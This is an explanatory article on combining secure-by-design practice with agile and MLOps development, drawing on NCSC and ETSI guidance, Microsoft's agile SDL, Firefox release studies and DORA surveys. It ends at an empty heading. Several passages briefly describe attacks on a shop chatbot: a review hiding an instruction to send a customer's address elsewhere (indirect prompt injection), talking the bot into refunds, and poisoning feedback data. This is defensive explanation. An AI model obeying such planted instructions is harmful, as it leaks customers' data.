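# Secure-by-design and agile development for machine-learning systems: release speed and robustness

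## What do secure-by-design and agile development each require?

In secure-by-design development, engineers build security requirements into a system's architecture from the start instead of adding them after failures. Agile teams build in short cycles, release often and revise their plans based on feedback. Both approaches were developed for ordinary software, where a program does what its programmers wrote. A machine-learning system also contains a model, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Companies now use both approaches, often at the same time, to build products around such models.

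### From waterfall to agile

Agile development replaced the waterfall method, in which a team finishes each stage of a project before starting the next, from requirements and analysis through design, coding and testing to operation. The usual citation for waterfall is Winston Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), although Royce warned in it that carrying out the sequence that way "is risky and invites failure". Nobody could fully work out a program's timing and storage needs on paper, so the team first saw them in the test phase at the end. A failure there could send the project back to its requirements, with an overrun of up to 100 percent. Royce still thought the basic approach sound and proposed five remedies. One was to do the job twice, so that the customer receives the second version. On a 30-month project, the team would spend about 10 months on a pilot.

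Readers adopted the diagram without the remedies. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and Incremental Development*, describe how the US Department of Defense required a strict single-pass waterfall in its software standard, began to undo this in 1987 and replaced the standard in 1994. The original standard's principal creator later expressed regret and said he had not heard of iterative development at the time.

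Other teams had been working in repeated cycles all along. An IBM division wrote the space shuttle's main flight software between 1977 and 1980 in 17 iterations of about eight weeks each, because the requirements kept changing. The same division built the command and control system for the first US Trident submarine in four iterations of about six months, after substantial specification work. Larman and Basili's history is good evidence that people built life-critical software in increments, sometimes with a lot of prior design, decades before anyone called this agile. It can't establish whether iteration beats waterfall on average, because Larman and Basili are advocates and picked their cases.

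The name "agile" dates from February 2001, when seventeen people met in Utah to look for an alternative to what the Agile Manifesto's *History* page describes as documentation-driven, heavyweight processes. In the wording that appears in the Project Management Institute's *Disciplined Agile*, they valued working software over comprehensive documentation, and responding to change over following a plan. Under the manifesto's twelve principles, teams should deliver working software every couple of weeks to every couple of months, preferably at the shorter end, welcome new requirements even late in development, and measure progress mainly by working software. None of the principles mentions security, though the closest calls for continuous attention to technical excellence and good design.

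Scrum, a widely used agile method, applies these principles in sprints, which *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) defines as fixed periods of one month or less. At the start of a sprint, the team picks items from the product backlog, an ordered list of work. During the sprint, it builds a usable addition to the product. At the end, it shows the result to stakeholders, discusses how it could work better, and starts the next sprint immediately. Work counts as finished only when it meets the team's Definition of Done, an agreed quality standard. A team that wants a security test in every sprint can include the test in that definition.

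Agile teams often begin with a minimum viable product, the smallest version that real users can use and that lets the team learn what those users need. A Pentagon task force recommended the same idea in 1987, before the phrase existed: "building a minimal version, putting it into actual use, and then adding functions" (quoted in Larman and Basili).

Frequent release also requires automated builds and tests. Under continuous integration, developers merge their changes into one shared copy of the code at least daily, and each merge triggers an automatic build and tests. Under continuous delivery, the team also keeps the software ready to release at any moment. A precursor to both is the daily build and smoke test, which Microsoft made routine in the 1990s. The company built the whole product every day and ran a quick check that it basically worked.

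### The working parts of secure by design

Much of the official security vocabulary for machine-learning systems comes from two documents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies. The standards body ETSI published EN 304 223 (2025), a European standard. The ideas in both come from older security engineering. For example, suppose an online shop wants a chatbot that answers customers, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The shop rents a language model, which reads and produces text, from a supplier and writes the rest itself.

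Threat modelling comes first. The team works out who might attack the system, what they would want and how they would get in, then decides how to respond while the design is still easy to change. For the shop, the attackers would include a customer who talks the bot into an undeserved refund and a thief looking for other people's addresses.

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. The chatbot can read the logged-in customer's orders but nothing else in the customer database. ETSI applies the same rule to the permissions an AI system has on any other system it connects to.

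A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can reach it. A careful designer keeps that surface small, and unused features enlarge it. ETSI gives the example of a model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, inside a product that uses only one. If the shop needs only text, it should close off image uploads. A first version that answers delivery questions but doesn't pay refunds would have an even smaller attack surface, so in this case a minimum viable product also helps security.

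Safe defaults protect people who never open the settings page. The NCSC advises that the most secure setting should ideally be the only option. Where users need a choice, the default should withstand common threats, and users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities. In the shop's case, refunds stay off until a manager switches them on.

Defence in depth means stacking several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. If a customer persuades the bot to approve a €5,000 refund, the payment code, which contains no machine learning, still rejects anything above €50, whatever text the model produces. A member of staff also looks at unusual patterns. These layers matter because ETSI warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even after their owners apply controls.

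The NCSC acknowledges that secure by design takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argues that this spending prevents costly redesigns later. Royce made much the same argument about late testing in 1970. The agencies give no figures for the saving. Their advice extends through operation and maintenance and, unlike waterfall, does not require a team to finish the whole design before writing code. DevSecOps (development, security and operations) is an attempt to fit security work into frequent releases by building automated security checks into the delivery process and making security part of the development team's daily job.

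### What can change in a machine-learning system

A conventional program mostly changes when someone edits its code. The shop's chatbot can change in five places:

- **Data:** the examples from which the model learned, and the documents it looks up during use, such as the returns policy.
- **Weights:** the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, which training sets and which determine its output.
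- **Prompts:** the text that goes into the model, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shop writes.
- **Tools:** other programs that the model can call, such as the one that pays refunds.
- **Surrounding code:** the website, the login, the filters and the payment rules.

The shop controls only some of these. If the supplier replaces the weights behind the service, the bot may behave differently even though nobody at the shop changed any code.

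Machine-learning teams work in a loop. They collect data, train a model on it, evaluate the model on examples it has not seen, deploy it to users and monitor what happens. Monitoring produces new data, and the loop starts again. The shop skips the training step because it rents its model, but it still has to evaluate, deploy and monitor every time it rewrites a prompt or adds a tool. Monitoring matters even when nobody changes the system, because what users ask can change. For example, if the model was trained on conversations about clothes and the shop starts to sell sofas, customers will ask about delivery slots and stairwells. Engineers call this difference between training data and data in use distribution shift.

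Attackers can also exploit the loop by flooding the bot with false feedback, which may corrupt the next version if a team trains on it. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The NCSC therefore tells developers to check user feedback before training a model on it. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is an attempt to give this loop the automation and frequent releases of ordinary software, with version records for data and models as well as code.

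Reliability, robustness and security are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job in actual use. A shop's bot is reliable if it gives the correct delivery date to 990 of every 1,000 ordinary customers. Robustness is how well the system keeps working under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. The bot is robust to misspelling if the date is still correct when a customer misspells half the words. A reliable bot can still lack robustness, because ordinary customers may never send the inputs that break it. Security is how well the whole system is protected against people who mean harm. If a stranger can read customers' addresses through a badly configured database, the shop has a security failure even if the model works correctly.

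Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, meant to make it act against its user. For example, someone posts a product review containing an instruction for any chatbot to send the reader's address to an outside website. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the product is any good, the chatbot fetches the reviews, including the hidden instruction. The attack can work because the model receives both the shop's instructions and the review as text, with no reliable barrier between them. In announcing its standard, ETSI (2026) called this indirect prompt injection, which distinguishes it from attacks that users type in themselves, and counted it among the risks that traditional software did not pose.

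Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The shop might pay three testers to spend a week trying to get refunds they are not owed. It would then fix the weaknesses they found before customers use the system.

### What the official guidance asks, and of whom

Twenty-three security agencies endorsed the 2023 guidelines, and companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The UK government drew on them for its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which ETSI turned first into a technical specification and then, in December 2025, into the standard EN 304 223. The guidelines have four stages, while the standard has 13 principles in five phases.

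| Phase | NCSC guidelines | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness; design for security as well as function; threat modelling; security in the choice of model | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Threat evaluation and risk management; 4. Human responsibility |
| Development | Supply chain; protection of assets; documentation; technical debt | 5. Protection of assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing and evaluation |
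| Deployment | Infrastructure; protection of the model; incident plans; responsible release; easy safe use | 10. Communication with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Monitoring of behaviour and inputs; updates; shared lessons | 11. Security updates; 12. Monitoring of behaviour |
| End of life | No separate stage | 13. Disposal of data and models |

The NCSC and ETSI documents overlap heavily, as their shared ancestry would suggest, but some of their differences affect release speed. The NCSC lists technical debt, the later work created by engineering shortcuts, as a separate concern and expects AI teams to accumulate a lot of it, partly because their development cycles are so rapid. ETSI has no matching principle. The NCSC advises developers to release a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming. ETSI requires a security assessment before release but does not specify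 the method. Under ETSI, the model's supplier, as "developer", has to test what it releases, and the shop, as "system operator", has to test again before deployment.

Neither document limits how often a company may release, although both advise developers to treat major updates as new versions. Both are statements of expert consensus and contain no measurements of how much any given practice reduces successful attacks.

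All of it is voluntary, though the wording of the standard can suggest otherwise. CISA presented the 2023 guidelines as recommendations and suggestions, while EN 304 223 repeatedly uses the word "shall". The UK government, whose code has nearly the same text, explains that "shall" marks a requirement of the voluntary code and "should" a recommendation. A firm therefore has to meet the "shall" provisions only if it claims to follow the code. The European Union (2024), in its regulation on standardisation, likewise defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". According to the foreword in iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223, but that deadline created no duty for companies.

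Some European standards carry more legal weight. ETSI's *Understanding standards* explains that the European Commission can request a harmonised standard to support a particular law, and manufacturers can then use it to prove that their products comply. EN 304 223 does not seem to have that status. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. The standards that will underpin the EU's AI Act come from a different committee, JTC 21 of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says only that EN 304 223 is positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions. The shop is more likely to be bound to the standard by contract, because a large customer or an insurer can require it as a condition of doing business.

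## Where do the two ways of working conflict?

Days after the NCSC guidelines came out in 2023, Kelts and Sharma (2023), in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, called agile development "a recipe for algorithmic disaster" unless companies seriously alter it. Governments were publishing principles for responsible AI without explaining how teams that work in short sprints could apply them. Kelts and Sharma argue that four common safeguards each depend on something that agile teams lack:

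- An impact assessment, which works out in advance whom a system could harm, requires a known final use. In agile development the use keeps changing.
- Checks on training data have to finish before training starts, and agile teams try to avoid delay.
- An audit requires records of who decided what, and agile teams write little down.
- Red teaming can expose a deep weakness, but a team in a hurry tends to patch it instead of rethinking the design.

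They add that agile teams split work into such small pieces that nobody feels responsible for the whole.

Kelts and Sharma's essay contains no measurements of agile teams. They concede that agile is better than waterfall in one respect, because waterfall teams find problems late, as Royce had warned. They also think the industry can't and shouldn't do without agile.

In some conflicts between secure-by-design and agile development, following one method means breaking a rule of the other. The rest come from a shortage of time or skilled staff, or from managers who reward only speed, and a company could fix these problems without giving up short development cycles. Older assessments of ordinary software help to distinguish the two kinds of conflict.

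### How agile principles affect security

*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) cites a count published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2006, which found that six of 14 agile principles had negative implications for security and two had possible positive ones. The Agile Manifesto has only 12 principles. The assessors probably got 14 by splitting up the one about motivated people, their working environment and trust in them.

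Goertzel and Winograd (2008) explain the reasoning behind such ratings in *Enhancing the Development Life Cycle to Produce Secure Software*, a report that the same department sponsored. They too rate six principles as obstructive, and for most of them they give a condition under which the objection no longer applies.

| Principle rated obstructive | When the objection falls away |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the customer through early and continuous delivery | The customer makes security an explicit priority and accepts a later delivery |
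| Welcome new requirements, even late | The customer allows time to assess how each change affects security |
| Deliver working software frequently | The customer ranks security above speed |
| Trust developers to get the job done | The developers know about security and have checkpoints and tools for it |
| Communicate face to face | No condition given |
| Measure progress by working software | "Working" also means dependable, trustworthy and resilient |

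Five of the six objections therefore concern priorities, time or skill. The Definition of Done can resolve the last one in the table. Face-to-face communication is a harder case because an outside expert who must judge the software independently needs written evidence. Goertzel and Winograd rate attention to technical excellence as helpful, along with simplicity, which makes security problems easier to see.

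These are experts' judgements of principles on paper. A tally of six against two does not measure how much harm or good each principle does. When Clark and colleagues examined rapid releases of the Firefox browser, they did not find the rise in vulnerabilities they expected.

### When the product's use keeps changing

Suppose the online shop's chatbot starts by answering delivery questions. The team lets it look up orders in the third month and pay refunds in the fifth. An impact assessment from the first month would not cover refunds.

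The team can revise its assessment along with the product. Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle for Agile Development* (2009) describes one way to do this. Microsoft designed the original Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of required security tasks, mainly for large products with long development cycles, such as Windows and Office. In the agile version, a team has three months to produce a baseline threat model of its product. After that, it models only the features and significant design changes in the current sprint. Under this process, the shop's team would ask in the fifth month, before any customer could try it, how someone might talk the bot into an undeserved refund.

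Agile teams often describe features as user stories, such as "a customer asks where a parcel is". Goertzel and Winograd recommend also writing "abuser stories", such as "a thief asks for a stranger's address", and turning the most serious into tests.

Working feature by feature can miss threats that appear only when features combine. A bot that only reads product reviews is fairly harmless, and so is one that only emails order confirmations. But a bot that does both could be manipulated through prompt injection into emailing a customer's address to a stranger. The two features may come from different people in different sprints. Kelts and Sharma warn of this kind of result, saying that undocumented choices by separate developers make a "dangerous alchemy". Someone has to review the whole system from time to time, and a rule about new features does not guarantee that anyone will.

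Their premise about final use also applies well beyond agile development. A supplier that rents out a general-purpose language model can't list all its customers' uses in advance, even if it plans each release for years.

### Finding time for checks

Clark and colleagues summarise a survey in which Carol Woody of Carnegie Mellon University asked agile developers how security work affected their projects. Several standard activities came out as at least partly incompatible with rapid delivery, including threat modelling, code review, risk analysis and review by outsiders. In *Research Revisited*, a Securosis blog post, a practitioner argues that the average sprint, at two weeks, is also too short for fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program malformed input to make it crash. The practitioner admits to having no meaningful statistics.

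Microsoft agreed that time was short, because some of its agile teams released every week and no team could complete the whole SDL in a week. The company therefore sorted security tasks by how often a team must do them. Some are due every sprint, such as running code-analysis tools and modelling threats to new features, and the team can't release until it has finished them. Others fall into three "buckets", for testing, design review and planning for incidents. The team does at least one task from each bucket per sprint and can't leave any required task undone for more than six months. One-time tasks, such as naming a security expert or moving to the latest compiler, have deadlines between one month and a year.

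Automation can do some of the security work required every sprint. In 2008, Goertzel and Winograd wrote that agile teams might find even automated code scanning impractical because it required expertise and special tools. A year later, Microsoft required such scans at least once per sprint and recommended running them daily or with every build. Fuzz testing doesn't have to fit inside a sprint. Once a team has set up the computers, the tests can run unattended, and people need to look only at the crashes. Threat modelling is harder to automate, and Microsoft warned that running tools alone does not make a product secure.

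Security work still takes time away from building features. Microsoft gives the invented example of a team that plans ten features for a four-week sprint. Two members who have never built a threat model read a book chapter about threat modeling and try it. They find that outsiders may be able to steal users' names and other data by inserting commands into database queries. One developer spends three days fixing this. To make room for all the security work, the team returns four of the ten features to the backlog, and it finishes the sprint on time. Postponing features to keep the release date is the usual agile way of handling a shortage of time.

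Microsoft acknowledged that this schedule lets a team release software without some of the checks, and that a short-lived product might never undergo them. The six-month limit can also be demanding. The testing bucket holds ten requirements, so if all ten applied, a team with four-week sprints would have to complete more than one per sprint. Microsoft reported that the SDL had cut vulnerabilities in its software by more than 50 percent, but it gave no such figure for the agile version.

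If a supplier trains a new machine-learning model every month, a check of the training data every six months would miss most versions. The 2009 task lists don't cover training data or models. Adapting them would be one part of what researchers call SecMLOps, the machine-learning counterpart of DevSecOps. A team that retrains every month would need to move its data checks into the every-sprint group. Training would still have to wait for the checks, as Kelts and Sharma point out, but automating the checks and giving them a fixed place in the schedule would make the wait easier to plan for.

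### Written evidence and independent reviewers

An auditor who arrives a year after a decision can't rely on conversations that nobody recorded. Goertzel and Winograd describe a more serious problem for independent testers, who learn how a system works from its documents and must avoid direct contact with the developers to stay independent. Agile teams, however, prefer conversation to documents and want everyone who works on the software to belong to the team.

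Goertzel, Winograd and colleagues add in *Software Security Assurance* (2007) that agile projects do not easily accommodate separation of duties or least privilege among developers. In many agile teams, anyone may change any part of the code. If the shop worked this way, the person who wrote the refund feature could also raise the €50 limit in the payment code. A security engineer would want a second person to approve that change.

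Independent review comes closest to a real conflict of principle. Putting a security specialist inside the team makes advice quick to get, but someone who helped design a feature can't give an independent verdict on it. A company can pay for both an embedded specialist and a separate reviewer, but it then has to wait for the reviewer. As a compromise, Microsoft has a security advisor review each sprint before release, mostly by confirming that the team has completed the required tasks and has no serious security bugs open. Microsoft saw it as an advantage that its process produced few documents apart from the threat model, but an auditor might disagree.

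Some documents suit short cycles better than others. Rindell, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen (2017), in *Busting a Myth*, describe a method in which the team documents the security architecture while writing the code and updates the document in each cycle. The document describes only the current system, so the team doesn't spend time on plans that it may abandon. The method's inventors had tried it only on paper. An auditor could learn from the document how the system works now, but not why the team rejected another design. Kelts and Sharma want teams to record those decisions too. They call for a partial return to documentation and accept that it will slow teams down.

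Rindell and colleagues reviewed 11 papers on secure agile methods, found security activities for every phase of development, and called the inherent insecurity of agile "a mere myth". Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that agile and secure development can work together. It can't show how often they do, because there were only 11 papers and most were proposals. By the reviewers' own classification, only four had empirical support, and one of those was tested on a student project. They also cite a team that used Scrum to build a security-critical system. The team delivered on time and on budget and met the security regulations, but struggled to make the security processes truly agile.

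### Quick fixes and redesigns

If testers talk the shop's bot into an undeserved refund, the team might block the phrases the testers used, but the next attacker would choose different words. The team could instead tighten the limit in the payment code. That is a better design and may take no longer, so a short sprint doesn't always rule out a proper repair.

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022. They recruited the engineers, who worked on products such as self-driving cars, advertising and banking, through professional contacts and open calls online. One engineer worked on a customer-support chatbot that sometimes made up the shop's opening hours, so the team filtered out any suggested reply that contained a time. The engineer had many such filters and found them more effective than retraining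 the model to answer correctly.

That is consistent with teams patching, but it also shows why patching can be reasonable. The filter stopped the wrong answers quickly, and retraining might not have. But the filter was a response to an ordinary error, and an attacker would look for ways around it.

Teams have to set aside time for a larger redesign. Microsoft suggests a "spike", a short side project in which the team searches old or risky code for security bugs, followed by another spike if it finds many serious ones. Agile rules allow a redesign, since it can go into the product backlog like any other work. The obstacle here is a choice about priorities. Microsoft declined to make security-only sprints mandatory because they would slow the release of features.

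### Who answers for the whole product

In Kelts and Sharma's account, each developer on an agile team sees a small task and goal, and pay and promotion depend on reaching such goals quickly. Developers may then tune a model to pass a particular check, or ignore a red team's warning because fixing the problem is nobody's job. Kelts and Sharma infer this from general research on how employees behave in companies and don't compare agile teams with others. Responsibility can also get lost in a waterfall project, when specialised teams hand work from one to the next.

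As a remedy, Kelts and Sharma propose that companies train specialists who understand both the technology and its security, safety, privacy and ethical problems, and put them inside engineering teams. Each team should also have an "ethics owner" to assess the bigger picture, and whistleblowers should have protection. Kelts and Sharma would also require companies to share what they learn about risks with the government and with one another, even where they would rather treat it as a trade secret.

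The part about specialists has a long history in ordinary software. Goertzel and Winograd included a security expert on the team among the additions that researchers had found practical, and Microsoft gave teams one month to name a security expert and a privacy expert. However, naming an expert does little if that person can't delay a release.

In Microsoft's process, missing a security task required every sprint blocks the release unless someone grants an exception, and longer exceptions can require more senior approval. In Microsoft's example, the team's own security expert can approve a two-week exception, but a six-month exception for the same task needs approval from senior management. Skipping a whole bucket also needs a senior manager's approval. Managers who want to skip security work for speed therefore need a named person to approve the decision.

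Six of the machine-learning engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed described on-call rotations, in which one engineer has primary responsibility for a model for a week or two and then writes up the major incidents. This settles who responds when a model fails after release, but not who should have questioned its design. Reported bugs also often piled up faster than engineers could handle them, so an ethics owner whose concerns joined the same queue might wait a long time.

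### Speed and checking in machine-learning teams

Shankar and colleagues concluded that velocity, validation and versioning determine whether a machine-learning product succeeds. Velocity is how quickly engineers can try ideas, ideally going from an idea to a trained model in a day. Validation means testing changes and discarding bad ones as early as possible. Versioning means keeping old models and datasets so that the team can investigate a failure or return to a version that worked.

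Early validation often made the engineers faster. At some companies, releasing a new model involved several stages and could take months. An idea that failed in the last stage wasted all of that time, so engineers first tried many ideas on stored data and kept the few that gave large improvements. A manager at a self-driving car company said the aim was to do more of the validation earlier "so the iteration cycle is faster".

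Validation slowed teams down when everyone had to do it the same way. At one self-driving car company, engineers had each copied the evaluation code and modified it slightly, which made the models harder to monitor and debug. A shared standard solves that problem, but people then have to wait for colleagues to review each new test. At another self-driving car company, changes had to go through a queue. An engineer there accepted the delay and said the team would much rather hold back a model than deploy a bad one. An engineering manager in advertising thought a standard evaluation also helped with speed, because it made it easier to get the rest of the company to approve a release.

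Versioning and velocity could also conflict. An engineer who rushes to fix a bug may not record the change, so only a few people then know how the system works. The interviews with engineers therefore give some support to Kelts and Sharma's point about missing documents.

These interviews predate ChatGPT, and most of the engineers trained their own models at the time. Shankar and colleagues asked how engineers evaluated and monitored models but had no set questions about attackers. "Validation" in their study mostly means checking that a model is accurate and useful to the business. Doing these checks early can save time by eliminating ideas that would have failed anyway. An early security check may instead stop a feature that works well and that customers want, and the team then feels the delay much more than the benefit.

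## Does releasing ordinary software faster make it less secure?

Experts who rated agile principles expected frequent releases to hurt security. Mozilla has released its Firefox web browser on both a faster and a slower schedule, which makes it possible to test that expectation. Like most evidence on release speed, the Firefox evidence concerns conventional software and may not apply to machine-learning models, whose behaviour nobody can check by reading code.

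### Firefox at two speeds

Before 2011, a new version of Firefox could spend a year in early testing and another year in beta, when outside users try a nearly finished version. In June 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version every six weeks. Each version took 18 weeks to prepare, with six weeks each for development, stabilising the code and beta testing. Mozilla kept to the six-week schedule by working on three future versions at once.

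Organisations that wanted fewer changes could install the Extended Support Release. Mozilla maintained each one for about a year and changed almost nothing except to fix serious security flaws. Clark and colleagues compared these with the rapid releases from early 2012 to spring 2013. On average, each rapid release added 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, while an update to the Extended Support Release added about 4,700. If new code brings new flaws, the rapid releases should have had far more of them.

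The rapid version had 465 known vulnerabilities and the slow version had 420. All 420 affected both versions, so about 90 percent of the rapid version's known flaws were in code that the two versions shared. Of the other 45, only five came from code that was new in the release current at the time.

Clark and colleagues also traced the 617 vulnerabilities that Mozilla disclosed between the first rapid release and version 20. Only 16 percent originated in code written under the six-week schedule, and the rest were in older code that Mozilla had carried over.

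These numbers don't fit the prediction that rapid releases would be a security disaster. The slow version does have a small advantage, since 465 is 11 percent more than 420.

### The honeymoon explanation

Clark and colleagues attribute the result to a "honeymoon effect". When new software comes out, attackers need time to learn how it works and adapt their tools, so it takes fairly long for anyone to report the first flaw, and later reports come faster. If a company keeps replacing parts of its program, attackers have to keep learning, and some flaws are deleted with the old code before anyone finds them. Clark and colleagues cite an older experiment by Jonsson and Olovsson, who had students attack a university computer system and concluded that inexperienced attackers were at a disadvantage. If the explanation is right, reusing old code can be risky, because attackers already know it.

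The Firefox data are weaker support for this than they first appear, because they include only vulnerabilities that someone reported and Mozilla published. If a criminal finds a flaw in new code and keeps it secret, the data look the same as if the flaw did not exist. Mozilla pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities and was buying about six a month, which should reduce the problem but can't remove it.

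The two versions also share too much code for a clean comparison of fast and slow development. About once a year, Mozilla replaced the slow version with a copy of the current rapid one, so features written in six-week cycles ended up in both. The study therefore compares users who get new features immediately with users who get them up to a year later.

Disclosures rose after the switch, from an average of 22 every six weeks to 30. Clark and colleagues argue that the new code can't have been the main cause, because most of these flaws were in older code. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the increase of more than a third. Perhaps more people were looking for flaws. The averages are also rough, because the counts ranged from none in some periods to more than 70 in another.

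Clark and colleagues emphasise that fewer than half of the flaws in rapid-release code (41.5 percent) were found while the version that introduced them was current. For a period of only six weeks, that share seems high if attackers needed a long time to learn the code. The true share is probably lower, because the study ended soon after the later versions came out and people will have found more of their flaws since.

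A simpler explanation for the small number of flaws in new code may be that testers removed the easy ones before release. Every version went through 12 weeks of stabilising and beta testing. Mozilla published the code throughout, so attackers could have started learning it up to 18 weeks before most users received it. Mozilla kept this testing when it sped up its releases, so if testing was responsible, a company that released every six weeks without those 12 weeks of checks shouldn't expect the same result.

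### What happened to testing

*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, examined how Mozilla's testing changed between 2006 and 2012, using 312,502 runs of 1,547 test cases, most of them manual. In a typical test, someone visited two websites, clicked the back button twice and the forward button twice, and confirmed that the right pages appeared. Such tests mainly catch regressions, where something that used to work stops working, and provide little evidence of how well the software withstands deliberate attack.

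Testing became narrower but more frequent under the new schedule. Testers had run almost 1,100 different test cases on Firefox 4, the last version under the old schedule, but ran 270 on Firefox 5 and only about 100 on Firefox 12. The median number of test runs a day rose from 51 to 127. A Mozilla quality engineer told the researchers that the team had cut its tests back to the areas most likely to fail, and considered this focus the greatest strength of the new schedule.

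The number of testers listed in the database fell even more sharply, from 6,010 for the old releases to 105 for the rapid ones. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to keep up, but a small professional team can't try the browser on as many different computers as thousands of volunteers. The engineer said Mozilla often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

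Some of these changes might have happened anyway, for example because volunteers moved to other Mozilla projects. When Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for the length of each release and the passage of time, the new schedule was still associated with fewer testers and fewer test cases. The rise in daily test runs came from the shorter gaps between releases. The database also leaves out much of Mozilla's automated testing, so total coverage probably fell less than the drop from 1,100 test cases to 100 suggests.

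Narrower testing did not clearly make Firefox worse. An earlier study, led by Foutse Khomh and published in 2012, compared the browser's bugs and crashes before and after the switch. As Mäntylä and colleagues summarise it, the number of bugs reported after release did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for the shorter time between releases. Developers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller proportion of them, and users of the rapid versions ran into crashes sooner after starting the program. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that the large volunteer community might have caught some of those errors earlier.

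### Frequent releases and borrowed code

Firefox is only one product. In *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks*, Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) looked at 10,000 packages from Maven, a system that Java programmers use to share and reuse code. Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies. For example, the online shop's website might use somebody else's package to read dates. If that package has a security flaw, the website may have it too until the team switches to a repaired version.

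Shafin and colleagues compared each package's number of releases per year with the average number of publicly known flaws in its direct dependencies. Packages with fewer than two releases a year averaged about 20 known flaws in their dependencies, and those with more than ten releases a year had fewer than five. The correlation was -0.50, where -1 would mean the points fall exactly on a descending line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring it gives 0.25, so release speed statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation between packages.

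A plausible reason for the connection is that each release gives a team a chance to pick up fixed versions of its dependencies. Packages that released often also had more up-to-date dependencies, with a correlation of -0.42 between release speed and how long the dependencies had been out of date.

But the study provides almost no evidence about flaws in a package's own code, which are the usual worry about rapid release. It counts only known flaws in the package's dependencies, so a package whose dependencies have none gets a perfect score even if its team writes a dozen new security holes into every weekly release.

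Even for borrowed code, frequent releases may not be the cause of better security. A well-staffed project can both release often and look after its dependencies, while an abandoned project does neither. Researchers have also had more time to find flaws in the dependencies of old releases. A team could probably get most of the security benefit by updating its dependencies promptly, whether or not it also adds new features.

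### Speed and stability in DORA's surveys

The best-known evidence that fast delivery needn't be careless comes from DORA (originally DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses five measures of how well a team delivers software. Three describe throughput, or how much change reaches users, and two instability, or how often releases go wrong.

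| Measure | What it records | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from when a developer commits a change until it is in use | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time needed to recover from a release that requires immediate repair | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that require immediate repair | Instability |
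| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned responses to an incident | Instability |

None of DORA's five measures includes security flaws. A release that exposes customers' addresses counts as a success if nobody notices for six months. DORA's findings are therefore more about reliability than security.

The research behind DORA found in 2013 that teams could sensibly release several times a day, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and more frequent releases. Small releases make failures easier to trace. If a release changes one thing in an online shop and the checkout stops working, the team knows what to undo, whereas after a release with 200 changes it would first have to find the cause.

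In 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people and sorted their teams into seven profiles. Two of the profiles, which together covered 40 percent of respondents, combined good throughput with low instability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

The survey doesn't fully support that claim. It shows that many teams report being both fast and stable, but good automated tests might be the reason for both. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a team with poor tests started releasing twice as often. Another 15 percent of respondents were in a profile with high stability and low throughput, so going slowly evidently works for some teams as well.

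### When AI writes more of the code

AI coding tools make this question more pressing because they let developers produce changes much faster. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent decrease in throughput and a 7.2 percent increase in instability. In 2025, more AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability.

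Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI raises throughput but often makes delivery less stable in organisations whose basic engineering practices are weak. The full report makes more cautious causal claims. It compares people in similar circumstances who use AI to different degrees, and measures use by asking how much they rely on AI, how much they trust it and how often they turn to it when they have a problem. AI use and instability might also be associated because teams with unstable delivery turn to AI when they have so much to repair. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before instability, because there is always pressure to move faster.

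DORA also considered whether instability still matters if teams can use AI to repair their mistakes quickly. It found no evidence that AI use reduced the harm. Unstable delivery was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is compatible with another finding, that 59 percent of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code, because good pieces of code can still fail when a team combines and releases them too fast.

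DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), the report links AI adoption to increases of 242 percent in incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) and nearly 60 percent in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, which doesn't fit with faster delivery, so they probably come from different groups or periods. The report's financial model uses a much smaller increase in the change failure rate, from 5 to 6 percent. The podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) adds that the report describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months before output rises.

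#### The Cursor study

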